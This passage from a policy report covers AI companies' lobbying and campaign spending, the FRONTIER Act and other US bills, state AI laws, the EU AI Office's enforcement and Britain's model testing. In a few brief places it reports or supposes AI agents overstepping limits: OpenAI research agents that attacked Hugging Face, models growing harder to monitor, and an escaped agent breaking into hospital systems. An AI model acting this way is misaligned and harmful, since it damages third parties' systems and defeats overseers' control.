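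The subjects they lobbied on are a little more informative. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) listed export controls among Nvidia's lobbying subjects, and these directly limit where Nvidia can sell its chips. Anthropic lobbied on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright and on antitrust protection for sharing information. All of these affect the companies' costs or sales, which gives some support to the second half of the hypothesis. However, Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautioned that lobbying disclosures do not reveal whether a company supported each provision or got what it wanted.

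Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks AI companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The companies were also lobbying on data centres, open models and the rules for releasing new models.

### Campaign money on both sides

Election spending is clearer evidence, because donors openly chose opposing sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Technology investors and executives launched it in August 2025. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national framework instead of separate state laws.

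Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave the group a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one affiliate in the network supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported in its filing that it had raised only $50.3 million directly.

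Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards and against preemption, is the main counterweight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that it has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic says neither of its two $20 million donations can be used to elect a candidate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

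This restriction matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explained that a nonprofit of this type may spend money on elections as long as they are not its primary activity, which usually means keeping the spending below half. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

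In the best-known contest, Alex Bores, who had written state AI safety rules, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a UA.News article citing CNBC, reported that Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent $8.3 million against him. A committee allied with Public First Action spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%.

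CNBC reported that by 20 October, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on candidates, while Leading the Future's network, on the other side, had spent about $34 million. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, but that total combines money from people who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

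A large budget did not guarantee results either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost.

The donors' interests only partly fit the hypothesis. Andreessen Horowitz funds many start-ups that want cheap access to models and few rules, but it has also invested in OpenAI. If regulation protected OpenAI from competitors, the firm would gain on that investment and lose on others. It evidently expects the losses to be larger, or it opposes regulation for reasons other than money.

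### Brockman's donations and OpenAI's policy

OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September, and Brockman signed the White House Accord for the company later that month. Yet the group he had funded was still spending millions in October to influence at least 48 congressional races. It was backing candidates such as Julia Letlow in Louisiana, who opposes what she calls "heavy-handed" regulation of AI.

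OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some leaders say they support regulation only because they know what the public thinks. Leading the Future's spokesman said it wanted a strong national framework, which sounds close to OpenAI's policy. OpenAI and Leading the Future could still disagree over a compulsory evaluation that delayed a model, since Leading the Future might consider the delay undue.

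The timing makes the contradiction less severe, because OpenAI's own policy was voluntary testing and federal preemption when Brockman first backed Leading the Future. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reported that he and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. He said he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

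By September 2026 OpenAI's policy had changed, and the Brockmans withdrew a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Brockman said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. The withdrawal brought his giving closer to company policy, but the committee kept the first $25 million.

Anthropic has been similarly inconsistent. It gave $40 million to a group that opposes preemption, then circulated a draft bill in October that would have overridden several kinds of state AI rules. Amodei's November principles moved the company back towards the group's position.

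### What academic studies have found

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies they oversee. A company could exploit that gap in knowledge by giving officials so much technical material that they come to depend on the company's account. Scholars call this information capture.

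*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the written comments that anyone can send when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for advice. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on AI from 40 such consultations by 10 federal agencies. They removed very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

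Comments from businesses cited fewer sources overall than other comments of the same length, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter sometimes cited its own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with evidence.

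That conclusion is narrow. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to persuade them in a public comment, and it can fund research that a university later cites. The researchers also excluded supplementary reports that commenters attached, so the study may have missed some of the evidence companies sent. The consultations covered AI policy generally, and only some of the questions would concern a safety regulator.

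Agencies may also cite a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their arguments, which Love thinks helps the agencies defend a rule in court.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined influence on research more directly. It found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The five included Meta's vice president for AI research and a co-founder of Databricks. Readers should have been told, but an undisclosed affiliation does not show that the company influenced the argument.

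Neither study tested whether companies take positions on a safety regulator because of their profits. The best available test is to compare those positions with what each company sells. Even a perfect match would not prove the motive, because a company may have good reasons to support a policy that also helps its business.

### Positions compared with business models

| Company | Main commercial interest | Position in 2026 | Fit with the hypothesis |
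|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising; publishing open models | No fixed review before release | Good |
| Nvidia | Selling chips to nearly all developers | No new laws | Good, though it goes further than its interests require |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services, closed and open models | Industry-funded body that starts with companies' own frameworks | Good |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and software | Wants clear rules; view on licences uncertain | Unclear |
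| Cohere | Selling models to businesses against larger rivals | Government rules that the largest laboratories do not write | Partial |
| OpenAI | Selling access to its models; planned share listing | Mandatory national rules, without a clear blocking power | Partial |
| Anthropic | Selling access to closed models; planned share listing | Outside evaluation and a government power to block models | Partial |

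Meta's position probably fits its commercial interests most clearly. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away, and free models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for theirs. A strict review of open models would weaken this advantage, and spreading powerful AI widely, as Zuckerberg advocates, would preserve it.

Nvidia benefits when more companies train and run models, and it now owns Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. A limit on the pace of development could reduce orders for chips, but a 30-day review would hardly affect orders because training would continue. Huang's rejection of all new laws therefore seems to go further than Nvidia's commercial interests would explain. He may fear that one rule would lead to others, a reasonable fear given that Nvidia has already lost sales to export controls.

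Google's plan would cost Google little at first, because each developer would write its own framework and choose its own auditor. Microsoft's old proposal to license data centres is another plausible case of raising rivals' costs, since large cloud companies could meet security standards more cheaply than small ones. Cohere has an interest in keeping larger rivals from writing the rules, but it accepts government regulation that would probably cost it money too.

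OpenAI's preference for CAISI could also serve its own interests. The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* pointed out that OpenAI wanted CAISI to be the primary institution for overseeing AI, and that nearly every AI company belongs to a related government consortium on standards. The column compared this to cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 request that Congress put an underfunded agency in charge of his industry instead of the more aggressive SEC. CAISI's tiny budget makes the comparison plausible. But CAISI also has more experience testing frontier models than most agencies, so preferring it is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

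OpenAI's changes of position are harder to explain by commercial interests. It sold access to its models throughout, but called for licences in 2023, voluntary testing in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2026. Its interests did change in some ways as it grew and prepared to sell shares. But growth should have made licences easier to afford, and OpenAI stopped asking for them.

Anthropic sells much the same products as OpenAI but has asked for considerably stronger government powers. It kept asking after the government had forced its best models off the market for nearly three weeks. A company concerned only with profit would be unlikely to want a regulator that could do this again. The October draft fits a commercial explanation better, because its high thresholds and the need for a judge would have protected Anthropic from most government orders.

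Amazon also fits the commercial explanation awkwardly. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, yet its chief executive raised with Bessent the security concerns that led to the June export controls. Amazon may have been protecting its other customers, but it put a valuable investment at risk.

Commercial interests therefore explain the opponents' positions better than the supporters'. They also seem to be a better guide to which part of a rule a company will resist than to whether it wants a regulator at all. Meta rejects a delay, Cohere rejects rules written by its rivals, and Anthropic tried to limit the government's power to shut its models down.

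### What else could explain the companies' positions?

Some AI leaders sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous. Musk called for regulation long before he founded xAI, and Anthropic is delaying its next model although no law requires it. PYMNTS noted that critics call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while improving his own models. He could answer that a cautious company at the frontier makes the technology safer, but this belief also allows Anthropic to keep making money. Belief in the danger cannot easily explain why OpenAI asked for weaker rules as its models became more capable.

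The wish for predictable rules fits the events of 2026 better, since frontier companies asked for a formal process after the June restrictions. Meta and Nvidia had less to gain from a formal process because they had not had a model held back in this way. The planned share listings add to the pressure, because investors would struggle to value a company whose main product the government might suspend without warning. Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The wish for predictable rules is also a commercial motive, but it doesn't depend on harming a competitor. It explains the demand for a clear procedure better than it explains Amodei's demand for a strict one.

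Fear of liability could also lead a company to support regulation, because following an official standard would help it argue in court that it had been careful. According to the L.A. Times column, Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that executives often talk as if no law applied to AI, although product liability and tort law already do. But if the companies mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits, they would probably ask for immunity in exchange for accepting a regulator. Anthropic has instead accepted continued liability, as has Huang, who opposes new rules.

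Employees also have some influence, and they have publicly pressed their companies for stronger safeguards. OpenAI staff warned in leaked messages that Brockman's donations were harming the company's reputation and could drive researchers to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which relayed a Semafor report. His decision to withhold the second $25 million is the best evidence that such pressure works. The pressure is also partly commercial, because a laboratory that loses its best researchers will soon have worse models to sell.

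## What have Congress and the states done, and which companies backed which bills?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law creating an AI safety regulator, though members had introduced bills ranging from compulsory testing to a permanent ban on superintelligence. California, New York and Illinois had passed narrower laws. Much of the argument in Washington is therefore about how a federal law would affect the state laws.

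### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that would have had to pass through up to eight committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that its drafters split it up. The safety rules went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

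The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, would give the Commerce Department an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. A developer's duties would grow with its size, and the larger companies would also have to meet all the duties of the smaller ones:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
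|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the department |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously |

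The verifier would examine a company's records, staff and systems, and the government would not test models itself. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident. Assessments would cover models that a company used only internally, so they could deal with cases like the break-in at Hugging Face.

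The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model expected to produce great medical advances could therefore pass despite a danger that would disqualify a less useful one. This is a defensible way to weigh risks, but it requires the verifier to forecast benefits as well, and companies are likely to offer optimistic forecasts.

If the verifier recommended a fix, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill would fine a company for not responding, but it does not expressly fine one for leaving the problem unfixed, although the under secretary's rules might add such a fine. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix such problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

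Fathom also praised the bill for holding verifiers accountable. Verifiers could lose their licences for poor work, but the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take on the work without this protection, but it would leave a careless verifier risking little more than its licence.

### Why one analyst judged Anthropic's draft weaker

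The Straits Times reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's October draft "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The House bill's text supports his complaints about emergency shutdowns and rule-making.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set the same casualty and damage thresholds for blocking a model, and both require the risk to be imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to convince a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use based on a preliminary finding, without warning the company if there was no time. In the earlier example, the Secretary could stop the release of the model that could enable a $2 billion cyberattack on Tuesday, but the $600 million attack would still fall below the threshold.

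This provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in federal court, but no court could lift a provisional one unless the company claimed the law itself was unconstitutional.

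A provisional order could last 45 days without a judge, more than twice as long as the government kept Anthropic's models off the market in June, but the bill would forbid a second one on the same facts. It would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Those officials could still restrict a model over a lesser danger, so the bill might not have prevented the June export controls.

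The other difference is who sets the standards. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. A verifier would need a licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, whereas Anthropic's draft only required evaluators to register.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic for proposing to override state rules, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done much the same. It offered stronger federal powers in return.

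### Compulsory tests and a ban on superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department the materials it asked for. The testers would examine dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries.

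A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not require the model to pass, so a developer could cooperate fully and still release it after an alarming report. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could then decide whether to require models to pass. Congress has not passed the bill.

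Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reported that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The bill would therefore stop companies from building such models as well as releasing them.

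The ban would be hard to enforce because someone would have to recognise a superintelligent model before a company finished building it. Common Dreams did not name an agency to do this or a test for it to use. The pause would be easier to enforce, since very large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. This bill had not become law by December either.

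### The fight over state laws

Republican leaders have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money.

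The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can still make a state law harder to keep. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

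The dispute also divides Republicans. In February the White House called a frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He also joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft.

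That draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months, and CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

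The July bill narrowed the clause to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July clause, which had no expiry date.

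The bill would apparently stop states from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents, while the federal reporting duty would cover only developers above the 10^26 threshold. A smaller company that lost control of its model might then have no duty under federal or state AI law to tell anyone.

### What each side would trade

Obernolte accepted federal safety duties that many in his party dislike, in return for a single national standard. Trahan accepted that standard in return for the safety duties, and told companies they would get "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass Congress and get the president's signature.

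Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. He said companies wanted a consistent standard across all 50 states, and that preemption was not an aim in itself. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would override only three kinds of rules, mostly for a handful of developers.

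EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a national standard that matched the strongest state protections. Ordinary legal principles would then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal rules. This would give companies more consistent rules, but much stricter ones than most of them want.

In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws. In September 2026, it instead described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that become a national baseline and Congress later writes them into federal law. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also warned against "state mission creep" and wanted federal experts to handle technical reviews and national security.

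Reverse federalism gives a company some of the benefits of a national standard without waiting for Congress, if the states copy one another. It would fail if a large state passed very different rules. Florida's attorney general had just proposed criminal penalties and a power to suspend AI companies, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not commented on the proposal. OpenAI evidently wants the states to lead only in a direction it likes. Anthropic has also become more favorable to state laws since its October draft.

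### California, Illinois and New York

In 2026, California's debate moved from what companies must disclose to who may check their claims. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private organisations, approved by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. Fathom promoted the idea. The licensed verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act closely resemble these organisations, but that bill would protect the verifiers, rather than the developers, from lawsuits.

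The original version of AB 1405 would have required people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill was designed to let officials block a model.

In September OpenAI backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, auditor standards, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Judging by their subjects, the bills most likely included SB 813 and AB 1405. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of the four the day before, but The Next Web did not report which.

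The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. According to Tam, the law will require annual independent audits of whether companies comply, starting in 2028. California's legislature had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. A company could pass the Illinois audits by following a weak safety plan, as it could with the audits Google proposed, but the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have to judge the plan itself.

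New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but still asked for a federal law. The investors behind Leading the Future funded the campaign against the act's author, Alex Bores, because they disliked the act.

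Companies have had limited success in stopping state laws. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, saying it would fragment regulation, but he signed it. Tam described the law's approach to frontier AI as narrower than that of the other three states, focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

### What the midterm elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 3 November Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll grouped the two together, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills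 rather than dangerous models.

The result strengthened Trahan's bargaining position. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

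Under this version, officials or courts would have to decide which law was more protective. That would be easy for a single deadline, since the federal 72-hour limit for reporting an incident is stricter than the 15 days California generally allows. It would be harder if a state required more frequent audits but let companies choose any auditor. Companies would still have to follow every stronger state law, so they would gain much less from the bill than from the July version.

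The elections raised the chances of a strong House bill much more than the chances of a signed law. Trahan can probably get a stronger bill through the new House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. His administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with allowing stronger state laws on top of federal ones.

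Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. The bills' supporters will have some help from a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. But some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Democrats also want to investigate Nvidia's chip sales to China.

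States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. New state laws would make the industry want full preemption more, but the Democrats who would have to agree to it now have less reason to.

The table shows the public positions that companies and industry groups took on particular bills. A blank cell means that no source reports one.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies and industry groups |
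|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | | | |
| FRONTIER Act | | | |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | | Amodei opposes any pause or ban | |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | | Amodei opposed it | |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Backed bills on the same subjects | | |
| Illinois SB 315 | | | |
| New York RAISE Act | Expressed support at signing | Expressed support at signing | Investors funded a campaign against its author |
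| Connecticut SB 5 | | | CCIA asked for a veto |
| Colorado AI Act (original version) | | | xAI sued |

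## How did governments outside the United States respond?

The European Union already had an office with the power to stop a model while Congress was debating whether to give a federal official that power. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Most other governments lack this authority over AI companies, so they have tried to secure access to American models or create an international body.

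### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Act covers models that companies sell or publish in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's June framework. The AI Office may demand documents, test a model itself and order corrections. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

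Companies do not need the office's permission to release a model. But the Commission can act without first convincing a judge or showing that a catastrophe is imminent, so its power is much broader than the one in Anthropic's October draft. A company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts afterwards. The law is less clear about models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

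So far the office has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that it sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked some of the leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

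In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The office may not have enough people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three advocacy groups and several researchers complained in an open letter that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about how much computing power a company has used, Uuk reported.

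American pressure is another obstacle. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when Brussels fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Removing a popular American model from the European market would probably provoke him more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would likely set the tone for years. After four months, there were no reports that the office had fined a frontier developer or restricted a model.

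### Who signed the code of practice

In 2025, before enforcement began, the EU offered companies a voluntary code of practice that they could sign to show that they were complying with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that do not sign have to prove their compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The table compares the Commission's list of signatories with what each company later said about oversight in the United States.

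| Company | Code of practice | Position on American oversight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed all three chapters | Each published a plan for oversight |
| Microsoft | Signed all three | Wants clear rules |
| Cohere | Signed all three | Wants government rules that its largest rivals do not write |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Musk called Hassabis's plan a good starting point |
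| Meta | Refused to sign | Opposes a fixed review before release |

xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act itself. Google signed, though it warned that the code could slow down approvals and expose trade secrets.

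The split in Europe therefore looks much like the later American one, with Meta alone among the large developers. xAI's partial signature also suggests that copyright was a bigger obstacle for some companies than safety testing. But a signature is only modest evidence that a company likes regulation, because the Act applies to everyone and signing is a relatively easy way to comply. The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* noted that companies that declined to sign would lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Meta accepted more legal risk to avoid the code, so its refusal is stronger evidence of its attitude to regulation than the other companies' signatures are of theirs.

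Cohere signed this code, which supports the claim by its chief executive, Gomez, that he objects to who writes the rules, not to rules themselves. Independent experts drafted the code for a public authority, which is close to what Gomez asked for in September 2026.

### Britain tests models without a law

The UK AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' agreement. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model from an American company.

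On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

A law making tests compulsory would only partly solve this problem. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but the American government could still stop the developer from sending it to London for testing, and the developer would then lose its British customers. The law would help most with companies that are merely reluctant to cooperate.

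Britain has no frontier AI bill, though observers expected one after the 2024 election. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government had rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down a model in an emergency. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The same month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government does not support the bill, which therefore has little chance of becoming law.

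Ministers have been cautious about compulsory testing, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic both support in some form. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that the government would look at regulation if it became a better way to keep the public safe, but that he did not want to obsess over "the mechanism". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, which leaves the decision about release to the companies.

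He also announced changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, which could lead to reports on serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the speech contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. In that case, if an escaped AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to tell the regulator, but the laboratory that built the agent might not have to.

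In response to the companies' proposals for a US-led body, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps draw up a single set of global principles and standards, and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported. Britain has the expertise for this role, but its reliance on the companies makes it harder to be strict with them. It needs access to their models, and it is getting up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*.

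### The companies' offer at the G7

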